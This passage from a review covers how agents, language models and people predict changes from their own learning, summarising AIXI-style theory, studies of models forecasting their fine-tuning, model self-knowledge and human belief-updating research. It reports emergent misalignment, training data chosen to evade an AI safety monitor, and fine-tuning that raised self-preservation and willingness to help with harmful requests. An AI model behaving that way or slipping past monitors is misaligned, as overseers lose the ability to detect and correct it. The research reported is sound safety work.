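| Finish its calculation and give a result | The approximate versions of AIXI and Self-AIXI that Catt and colleagues tested |
| Give lower bounds that rise towards the answer | AIXI's weighted average of environments |
| Give guesses that converge on the answer, with no way to tell when they are close | Some reflective oracles; Self-AIXI with such an oracle; a version of AIXI that accepts any action within ε of the best |
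| None of these | AIXI itself, with an unlimited horizon; other reflective oracles |

A limit-computable agent is easier to approximate than AIXI, but it couldn't count on its approximation being accurate by any particular deadline. Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents are also idealized, since they consider every computable universe and the optimal version plans over an infinite future. Meulemans and colleagues regard them as a theoretical model for AI agents built on large predictive models, which also predict both their own actions and their observations.

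Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, starts from agents with limited resources. He argues that finite sets are enough to define an AI system, because our universe is finite. His self-modelling agent learns an approximate model of itself and uses it to answer questions that don't arise for an agent with unlimited computation, such as how much it would gain from a faster computer. The agent lacks the computing power to simulate a faster version of itself, but it might estimate the benefit from how its results have varied with the resources it had. Hibbard also wants the agent to use its self-model to avoid being predictable to other agents, and to keep its utility function consistent with the definition its designers gave it. Because it is difficult to prove that such a system will behave ethically, he proposes estimating and minimizing the probability that it will fail.

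## Experiments on whether language models can predict their own training

Ideal agents such as Self-AIXI can learn to predict themselves because theorists include the right hypotheses among those the agents consider. Developers do not build language models this way. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on a huge body of text. We can only find out by experiment whether a language model can predict its own learning.

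Most of the experiments so far concern fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to give the answers in the examples. The same weights produce all of its other answers, so those can change too. Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on many other subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. An agent deciding whether to approve its own fine-tuning would need to foresee such effects.

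Researchers have set language models three different tasks:

- **Predicting present behaviour.** How often does the model now abandon a correct answer when a user objects?
- **Predicting its own behaviour after training.** How often would it do so after fine-tuning on a thousand conversations in which an assistant flatters its users? This is self-forecasting.
- **Predicting another model's training.** How would the same conversations change a different model?

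In the self-forecasting experiments, the model answers from the text in its prompt. It can't inspect its weights or try out the training first.

### Forecasting failures before training

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 5,000 questions of the form "if we fine-tune this model on these data, will this failure become more common?" The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, flattery and resisting shutdown. Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one fault in one field, chosen so that an AI safety monitor would not flag them. Six contain correct answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two public collections of conversations, and most of these datasets have faulty examples mixed in.

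To determine the correct predictions, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and tested them before and after. The test for each failure has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four answers, one of which is bad. The model answers each question 20 times. In one question, a user says that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move, and the bad answer is to agree enthusiastically.

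The failure counts as having emerged if the rise in the rate of bad answers passes two tests. First, the rise must be statistically significant at the 5% level when the researchers compare the model's answers to the same questions before and after fine-tuning. Second, it must exceed the model's usual drift, which they estimate by fine-tuning the model on the six harmless datasets. The threshold is the average rise in those six runs plus a multiple of their standard deviation. For example, if the average were 0.4 percentage points, the standard deviation 0.3 and the multiple 2, the threshold would be 1 point. A rise from 3% to 3.8% would then be too small to count, even if it were statistically significant.

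Chen and colleagues tested forecasters on 426 questions about the five most capable models and nine datasets that they had set aside. The failure emerged in only 95 of these cases, so a forecaster that always answered "no" would be right 78% of the time. A more informative measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, with ties counting as half. For example, if a forecaster gives 0.6 and 0.3 to two cases in which the failure emerged, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to three in which it didn't, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, not on whether they are accurate, so dividing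 them all by ten wouldn't change it.

To forecast its own training, each of the five models received a description of the failure with ten sample questions, 100 of the training examples, its own current rate of bad answers, and the rule for deciding whether the failure had emerged. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.448.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model about to undergo the training | 0.448 |
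| Best directly prompted model, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.653 |
| Open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| How often the failure emerged in earlier runs, and nothing else | 0.713 |
| Leading models shown how weaker models changed on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 |

It is safer to conclude from this score that the models showed no skill than that they were systematically wrong about themselves, because chance could easily have put it below 0.5. Even if all 426 cases were independent, a guesser's score would have a standard error of about 0.03, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of the cases share a model or a dataset. Chen and colleagues add that these models were weaker than the outside forecasters, so they may be bad at forecasting any model, not just themselves. Testing this would require asking each model to forecast the others as well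 as itself.

The stronger models didn't do very well either. Chen and colleagues tried 17 of them, and their scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. The decomposed forecaster, which did best, splits the problem into steps:

1. GPT-5 samples one or two hundred of the 1,000 training examples and writes a short report on their faults.
2. Another model reads the report and scores how coherently the data push towards each failure.
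3. A formula fitted to 2,336 earlier outcomes combines four numbers: the score for the failure in question, the highest score for any failure, how often this failure emerged in earlier runs, and how often the target model already gives the bad answer.

The third of these numbers alone scores 0.713, better than any directly prompted model. But it gives the same forecast for every dataset, so it can't show which data to avoid. When Chen and colleagues compared only cases involving the same failure, it scored exactly 0.5, while a forecaster that also read the data scored about 0.80.

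Given the same four numbers in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol ordered the cases almost as well as the formula, with an AUROC of 0.785. Its probabilities were much less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.206 compared with 0.134 for the formula. Giving every case a probability of 22% would have given an error of about 0.173.

Only the last of the four numbers depends on the target model, and the formula gives it little weight. The best forecaster therefore relies mostly on the data and uses almost no information about the model being trained. Yet models differ in how they react to the same data. Chen and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the variation in outcomes comes from the way particular models respond to particular datasets, although this figure includes noise. A model that could predict its own responses could therefore have improved the forecast.

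The results might not carry over to other behaviour or other kinds of training. When Chen and colleagues used the forecaster to remove suspect examples from a set of real conversations, the models they then trained chose fewer bad answers in the multiple-choice test, but in simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 the benefit was within the margin of error. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, not reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores.

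### Forecasting changes in character

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict in which direction their traits would change. They studied 24 traits, including agreeableness, power-seeking and a tendency to claim sentience, in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They fine-tuned each model on 50 answers that displayed one trait, then had another model score the fine-tuned model's answers for all 24. A change in any trait other than the intended one is called spillover.

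Some of the spillover was surprising. Training the models to be cooperative made them more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests. Training them to claim sentience made them more inclined towards self-preservation.

Hunter and colleagues asked each model whether training on one trait would raise, lower or not change another, and let it reason before answering. In one version of the question, they replaced the name of the trained trait with five of the training examples. The models predicted the direction correctly 60% of the time, compared with 64% for an outside model, Claude Opus 5.5.

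Hunter and colleagues also measured how well each method ordered the changes from the largest fall to the largest rise. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The results for fine-tuning were:

- 0.24 for the models' predictions about themselves;
- about 0.35 for Claude's best predictions;
- 0.58 for the average effect of training the same model on other traits;
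- 0.58 for the effect of instructing the model to display the trait, without training it;
- 0.71 for the effect of the same training on the other two models.

Claude gave one set of forecasts for all three models, so it can't have relied on knowledge specific to any one of them, yet its forecasts were slightly better than the models' own. Claude is a much stronger model and could read the definitions and questions of all the trait tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-knowledge. But any advantage the models had from predicting themselves was too small to offset Claude's advantages.

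The third figure in the list shows how much the models failed to predict. Much of the change in a model had little to do with the trait in the training data. Whatever the researchers trained it on, Qwen3.5-9B tended to move back towards its base version, claiming sentience more often, refusing fewer harmful requests and showing less care for the user. Knowing this tendency alone would have let it predict the spillover into its other traits far better than it did.

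The result for instructions is more encouraging. Told to act cooperatively, a model also changes in other ways, and these changes resemble the ones that training on cooperation would cause. So its behaviour under instruction contains information about its later self that its answers to direct questions don't. Someone who wanted a model to forecast its training might do better to have it act out the result and then measure what it does. (The figure comes from two of the three models, since the base version doesn't take such instructions.)

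Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. A single model judged all the answers, though a second judge mostly agreed with it. Some of the traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, overlap in meaning, which makes part of the spillover easier to predict.

### Forecasting other training runs

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, found that language models can forecast some features of another model's training run quite well, so the poor results above may not mean that the effects of training are impossible to foresee without doing it. They collected 682 real training runs, showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run along with its settings, description and code, and asked for the rest of the curve.

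Skill here is one minus the ratio of a forecast's error to the error from repeating the last value seen. Many of the curves show loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text it trains on and usually falls smoothly. On these curves, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.66, so its typical error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value. The best method that extrapolated the curve without reading about the experiment scored 0.62. On the much noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best extrapolation method scored 0.13.

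In most of these tests, the forecaster could already see which way the run was heading, which an agent predicting its own training cannot do. Zhao and colleagues removed this advantage in one experiment. They trained a small model 72 times and froze part of it after the first 20% of training in half of the runs, so the early curves showed no sign of the change. From a written description, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs, while picking the run with the lower loss at the time of the forecast was right 46% of the time. The direction isn't hard to guess, because a model that stops learning in one part will usually fit its data less well. But GPT-5.6 Sol also came close on the size of the effect, predicting that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098 when it actually raised it by 0.116.

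The forecasters were much worse at spotting runs that were about to fail. When a failure was 2% of the planned training away, the best models distinguished failing from healthy runs with an AUROC of 0.73. In a more realistic test that allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, none of them caught as many as half of the failures.

In all three studies, records of similar training helped more than asking for a judgement without them. GPT-5.6 Sol's error in predicting loss curves fell by 39% when Zhao and colleagues also showed it the complete curves of three related runs. Chen and colleagues' forecasters improved when they saw how weaker models had changed on the same data. In Hunter and colleagues' study, the best predictor was how the same training had affected other models. An agent that wants to predict how training will change it should therefore look first at how that training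 changed others.

### Whether a model's account of itself is about itself

A model presumably needs to know how it differs from other models now before it can say how training will change it in particular. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this knowledge with nine behavioural evaluations, using six small or medium-sized models and three leading ones. They tested the leading models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

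Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, in each of many academic subjects. They then asked the model to predict these rates and scored its predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly. Given only a description of the situation, Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject.

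Across all the evaluations, the average correlation between the model's predictions and its behaviour was 0.04 when it was given only a description. The correlation rose to 0.19 when the model was also given its measured rates under other conditions, and to 0.24 when it was given the exact test questions. These increases aren't clear evidence of self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar used the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted the model's behaviour at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Another model given the same measured rates also predicted the behaviour better than the model itself did, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19.

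The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35, though this comparison is somewhat unfair because averaging many answers reduces random error. A fairer test compares each model's answers with its own behaviour and with the behaviour of the other models. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, so the answers matched the model's own behaviour barely better than they matched that of the others.

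The models differed from one another in ways that self-knowledge could help predict. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation was specific to the individual model. The share was only about 4% for academic ability, since models tend to find the same subjects hard, but about 97% in some tasks where a model has to follow a company's rules while dealing with customers. The models' answers also contained a little information that the average behaviour of other models didn't provide. This could come from slight self-knowledge or from reading the test questions well.

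Asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general had one clear effect. Its predictions of harmful behaviour, when made from a description, were 15 percentage points lower. Someone who wants to know how often a model will lie would therefore do better to ask it how often such models lie. The leading models were not clearly better at any of this than the smaller ones, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small gain.

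### The case for privileged access

In the earlier *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second word, and compared them with other models trained to make the same predictions. They concluded that the models had privileged access to their own behaviour, meaning that they knew things about it that outsiders didn't. Blandfort and Pawar consider this comparison weaker than their own, because an outside model that learns from a limited number of examples may fail only because it has too little data.

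They also repeated this kind of training. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting features of its answers to new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 43%. But its predictions of how often it behaves in certain ways barely improved, with a correlation of 0.18 before training and 0.19 after. Three other models showed much the same pattern. So Binder and colleagues may well have found a real ability, but it seems to be the ability to anticipate a particular answer rather than to know one's general habits.

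Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that training can teach a model to report the answer it will give to a prompt because its internal activity already contains information about that answer when it reads the prompt. They suggest that a tendency across many situations is harder to report because it isn't present in the model's activity at any one moment. If they are right, self-forecasting should be harder still. The answer a model would give after training depends on weights that don't exist yet, so the model couldn't find it in its present activity.

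*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) found evidence of privileged access in models that had no special training for it. In one of its four tasks, a model must name a particular word, such as the fifth, in the answer it would give to a prompt. In another, it must identify which of five versions of a question led to an answer it gave. On average, the models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. This conflicts less with *Strangers to Themselves* than it seems to, because most of the tasks concern a single answer to a single prompt.

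One task tests more directly what an agent can foresee about its own thinking. Naphade and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and recorded what it chose after reasoning step by step. They then asked it to predict that choice without reasoning first. Its predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were, so it could partly predict the outcome of its reasoning in advance.

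Something other than self-knowledge could explain this result. In a related experiment on Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that asking the model for a prediction made it spread its attention more widely over the text. They conjecture that this leads it to analyse the dilemma more carefully. If so, the question may only have helped the model judge the dilemma better, which would bring its answer closer to the one it reaches by reasoning.

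In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how an edit to a prompt would change their answers. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The training made models considerably better at predicting such effects, even for kinds of prompts they hadn't been trained on. The researchers don't claim that this improvement reflects privileged access, since a model could instead have learned what generally misleads models like it.

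They also gave an outside model tools that describe the internal activity of the model it was studying. With these tools, it predicted the effects of edits no better than it did from reading the conversation alone. This suggests that letting models inspect themselves with present tools wouldn't do much to improve their poor results in self-forecasting.

A model can sometimes report a change in itself after it happens. Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. Afterwards, the model was much better at naming the first word it would use, although it had not been trained to do so. Such reports are useful for checking what training has done, but they can't help an agent decide beforehand whether to undergo it.

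### How training in self-prediction moves its target

To teach models about their own habits, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each of four models answered "yes" to various kinds of questions, then fine-tuned each model to state its own rates. In each training example, the model is given several questions of one kind and must say how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer is the measured rate.

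This fine-tuning also changes how the model answers the questions, which can make its trained prediction wrong. Suppose a model says "yes" to 60 questions out of 100, so the researchers train it to predict "60". The training happens to make it more agreeable, and it now says "yes" to 72. Its prediction is wrong because it describes the model before training. The researchers then train the original model to predict "72", and the resulting model says "yes" to 75. If they train the original to predict "75", the result says "yes" to about 76, and further rounds settle there. This number is a fixed point, like the 0.6 at which the student's credence in finishing her essay settles. If the model reacted more strongly to its training, the rounds might never settle.

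In the real experiment, the amount of change varied a lot between models. Blandfort and Pawar measured how readily each model says "yes" on kinds of questions left out of training. This measure moved by only about 0.05 in Gemma-4-31B, which nearly reached a fixed point in one round, but by 0.27 in Llama-3.3-70B. The correlation between Llama's predictions of this tendency and its behaviour still rose from 0.46 to 0.93. Blandfort and Pawar nevertheless conclude that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be. This is compatible with the high correlation, because correlation ignores errors that are the same everywhere. A model that predicted every rate exactly 12 points too low would still have a perfect correlation.

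The training can also make a model's self-descriptions more accurate by making the model behave more like other models. On an evaluation of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22, but the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13. Only the remaining 0.09 could reflect knowledge specific to Llama itself. For Gemma, the corresponding gain was 0.29.

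These gains didn't reliably extend beyond the behaviour trained on. A model that learned to state its rates for one kind of behaviour didn't reliably get better at predicting other kinds, or at using the exact test questions when it saw them. Blandfort and Pawar trained the models on what they had already done, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn to forecast training it has not yet had. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained an open model on the outcomes of earlier fine-tuning on other models. Its AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.682, but reached only 0.542 when they trained it on its own written reasoning instead of the outcomes alone, possibly because the reasoning that passed their filter came mostly from cases in which nothing went wrong.

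## Studies of how people predict their own learning

People should find it easier than language models do to predict their own learning, because they can remember learning many things before. Psychologists have tested this by asking people how much they will remember, how fast they will improve at a skill, and how much their character will change. Economists have tested whether anyone could predict how people's credences would change. People make systematic mistakes in both kinds of study, but only some of these mistakes are incoherent.

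### Predicting the effect of further study

In *A Stability Bias in Human Memory*, Kornell and Bjork (2009) asked students to predict how well they would remember pairs of words. In the first of twelve experiments, 40 students saw 24 pairs for three seconds each. Half the pairs were easy, such as "hill–valley", and half were hard, such as "clemency–idiom". The students were then tested by seeing the first word of each pair and having to supply the second. Different groups studied the pairs and took the test one, two, three or four times. When students first studied each pair, they estimated their chance of remembering it on their final test.

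Recall rose by 36 percentage points between the first test and the fourth. The predictions for the fourth test were only 8 points higher than those for the first, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Kornell and Bjork then tried several ways of drawing the students' attention to the extra study:

| What the students did | Number of students | Actual gain (points) | Predicted gain (points) |
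|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted one test, the same for every pair | 40 | 36 | 8 |
| The same, with no tests between study sessions | 40 | 24 | −7 |
| Predicted different tests for different pairs | 20 | 53 | 3 |
| The same, after a warning that they would improve more than they expected | 20 | 48 | 15 |
| Predicted both the first and the fourth test for every pair | 25 | 51 | 20 |

The last row shows that students do believe studying helps, although they expected less than half the actual benefit. They hardly used this belief when the question didn't force them to compare two tests.

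The students sometimes overestimated their memories too. In the twelfth experiment, 15 students who were due to take a single test predicted that they would remember 35% of the pairs, but they remembered 5%. Another 15, who were due to take four tests, predicted 30% for the fourth and remembered 71%. Both groups seem to have judged how well they knew the words at that moment and assumed that this wouldn't change much. Kornell and Bjork call this tendency stability bias.

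In experiments on forgetting that Asher Koriat and colleagues published in 2004, some people predicted their recall after a single delay. Those asked about a long delay expected to remember about as much as those asked about ten minutes, though actual recall fell sharply over time. People who made predictions for several delays were quite accurate. Forecasts of learning were harder to correct, as the third row of the table shows.

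Remembering their own progress doesn't help people much either when they predict how much they will learn. After four tests, students could say accurately how many word pairs they had got right on the first. But when the students who had just gained 53 points imagined starting again with new words, they predicted a gain of only 20 points.

*The Ease of Processing Heuristic and the Stability Bias* (Kornell, Rhodes and colleagues, 2011) reports the same pattern with single words. People predicted that they would remember a word better when it was printed in larger type, but the larger type didn't improve their memory. Further study did improve it, yet hardly changed their predictions. This supports the explanation that people base their predictions on how easily they can take in a word now.

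All of this evidence comes from word lists, which people learn quickly. Kornell and Bjork accept that predictions might be more accurate for material that people learn more slowly, such as textbook passages. They also cite a 1985 study by Coyne in which people predicted the effect of study time very accurately. The participants made all their predictions before seeing any words, so they could base them only on the study time.

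### Predicting improvement at a skill

Learners may also misjudge how fast they will pick up a physical skill. In *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011) studied products that take practice, such as computers and sports equipment. They found that after a first try, people underpredict how quickly they will acquire the skills they need. In the earlier *Essays on Consumer Learning and New Product Adoption*, Billeter (2008) studied the question by asking people to trace shapes in a mirror, fold T-shirts and type on a Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the letters differently from a standard keyboard.

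Rice Business' *Why Product Trials Can Backfire* describes research with more than 300 participants. They overestimated how good they would be before they tried, and one bad attempt then made them too pessimistic. The students with the word pairs also overrated their first performance and underrated their later gains, but they did both at once. Stability bias could explain the pessimism in both cases, since a beginner who judges her future skill by her present skill will expect too little. This pessimism could lead people to give up after the first attempt and never find out how quickly they would have improved.

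### Predicting changes in character and taste

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. They would also overpay for a future chance to enjoy something they currently liked.

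The study of the "end of history illusion" doesn't establish that people's predictions of their own change were wrong. *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (Jarrett, 2013) objects that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves rather than data on how much they had actually changed. If people exaggerate their past changes, accurate predictions could look too low by comparison.

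The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different problem, which the writer David Berreby reported. Suppose a woman thinks that each of five tastes, such as her favourite food and music, has a 20% chance of changing within ten years, independently of the others. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same. But the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. She can therefore expect to change while predicting no change in any particular taste. She doesn't have this problem when looking back, because she knows which tastes changed. Berreby adds that only one of the studies, the one on personality, asked about past and expected changes in the same way.

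A similar problem can arise with a personality score. Suppose a man rates his sociability at 5 out of 7 and thinks that in ten years it will be either 4 or 6, with equal probability. If a researcher asks for a single prediction, 5 is a sensible answer, even though he is certain his score will change by one point. These objections leave open whether people underestimate how much they will change. The evidence for stability bias is stronger, because Kornell and Bjork measured what people later remembered.

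### A test for foreseeable changes in belief

The expectation form of the Reflection principle requires an agent's present credence to equal her expected later credence. This is hard to check directly because an observer sees only one of the later credences she might have had. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) derives a test that combines many changes in belief and doesn't require knowing what evidence caused them.

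Let p be an agent's credence in some claim today and q her credence tomorrow. The test compares two quantities:

- the movement of her belief, (q − p)²;
- the fall in her uncertainty, p(1 − p) − q(1 − q).

The quantity p(1 − p) is largest at 1/2 and is 0 when she is certain. Subtracting the second quantity from the first and simplifying gives

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q).

p is known today, so the expected value of the right-hand side is (2p − 1) times the expected value of p − q. This is 0 if her expected credence tomorrow is p. The same is true of every later day, so over any period the expected sum of her squared daily changes in credence equals the expected fall in p(1 − p).

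For example, suppose someone will toss two fair coins in turn. An observer's credence that both will land heads starts at 1/4. If the first coin lands tails, the credence drops to 0 and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the credence rises to 1/2, a movement of 1/16, and then goes to 1 or 0, which adds 1/4, for a total of 5/16. Each case has a probability of 1/2, so the expected movement is 3/16. The uncertainty starts at 1/4 × 3/4 and ends at 0, so it also falls by 3/16.

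The test detects the woman's overreaction to the morning sky. Her credence in rain goes from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, and then to 1 or 0 once she sees the afternoon's weather. The first step adds 0.09 to both her movement and the fall in her uncertainty. But when she is at 0.8, the real chance of rain is only 0.6, so her expected movement on the second step is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, while her uncertainty falls by 0.16. These figures are the same when she is at 0.2. In total she moves by 0.37 on average while her uncertainty falls by 0.25, a ratio of 1.48.

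The formula also shows that movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty when credences tend to drift back towards 1/2, as hers do on average from 0.8 and 0.2. If p is 1/2, the right-hand side is 0 whatever q is, so the test can't detect any mistake in a step that starts there. Someone whose credence always went from 1/2 to 3/4 would pass the test despite obviously violating the rule.

A more familiar check is calibration. A person is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims she gives a credence of 80% turn out to be true. Someone who forgets all her earlier evidence and responds correctly to the latest piece can be perfectly calibrated, but she fails the movement test because she keeps changing her beliefs without becoming more certain.

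### Forecasters, markets and experiments

In a 2019 working-paper version of the article, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers could update their forecasts whenever they liked and made about 593,000 in all. Their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average, which suggests a stable personal habit.

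Careless reporting could produce the same result, because random errors in the reported credences add to movement. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that, for a forecaster whose true credence was 50%, these errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points to account for the excess, which they considered implausibly large. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, a 2026 paper that applies the test to a language model, also considers this kind of noise.

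They also tested a baseball website's algorithm, which estimates each team's chance of winning as a game goes on. Over 11,753 games, its estimates moved about 7% too little. They then treated the odds on about 286,000 sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair as credences, and found that these moved 4.6% too much. When they left out very small trades, the excess dropped to 1.2%.

The ratio can be close to 1 even when people make mistakes, because the mistakes can cancel out. Overreacting to new evidence raises the ratio and underreacting lowers it. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) found that people do both. In one experiment, 500 participants saw a card from one of two decks. The green deck had more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck had more diamonds than spades. If 55% of the green deck and 45% of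 the purple deck are spades, a spade makes it 55% likely that the card came from the green deck.

The movement test would have been useless here because the decks were equally likely at the start, but the researchers could calculate the right answer. Participants overreacted when the majority suit made up less than about 60% of a deck, and they responded to the weakest evidence as though it were twice as strong. They underreacted to strong evidence. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter of a game, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth.

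Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people know which way the evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat all evidence as closer to medium strength. They found a similar pattern in the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. The beliefs about the index implied by these prices moved too much when the options had months to run, and too little or about the right amount in the last two weeks.

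### Errors of direction and errors of size

Someone predicting how her own belief will change can be wrong about the average direction of the change or about its size. If she trusts her later self but expects her credence in rain to rise on average, she violates the Reflection principle and is incoherent. She is still coherent if she correctly expects no average change but thinks her credence will move by 0.1 when it will move by 0.3, because the principle doesn't fix the spread of her later credences.

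In stability bias and pessimism about new skills, people mostly misjudge how much they will improve. A student can coherently expect to remember more words after more study, because the principle doesn't require her *ability* to stay the same on average. She can also coherently expect too small an improvement. Someone can likewise coherently expect their tastes to change, such as by coming to prefer quieter music in ten years.

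One of Kornell and Bjork's results involves credences in a fixed claim. Each time the students due to take four tests studied a word pair, they estimated their chance of remembering it on the fourth test. Their estimates averaged 30%, 28%, 41% and 62% over the four rounds of study, and they remembered 71% of the pairs on that test. Anyone who had seen the experiment before could have predicted that the estimates would rise. A student who foresaw this, and thought the later estimates would be better informed, should have raised her own at once. But nobody asked the students what they expected to predict later. They may have expected their estimates to stay the same, in which case they were wrong about their memories but not incoherent.

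The same caution applies to the geopolitical forecasters. The movement test measures the changes in belief that actually occur, while coherence depends on the changes the person expects. The woman in the valley, who thinks clouds make rain 80% likely when the true figure is 30%, satisfies the Reflection principle by her own credences. Yet when she learns whether it rained on cloudy days, her belief moves on average by 0.30 more than her uncertainty falls. An excess of 20% could therefore come from faulty updating or from sound updating that starts from false beliefs about the world.

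Records of people's credences do little to separate these explanations. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Molavi that the distribution of credences people come to hold is consistent with conditioning as long as, roughly, the average of those credences gives no weight to anything they had ruled out at the start. Almost any pattern of overreaction is therefore consistent with conditioning. Bohren and Hauser (2023) worked out what researchers can test if they also ask people to forecast their own later credences. Researchers could then check whether a person expects her credence to drift and, separately, compare the size of the changes she expects with those that occur.
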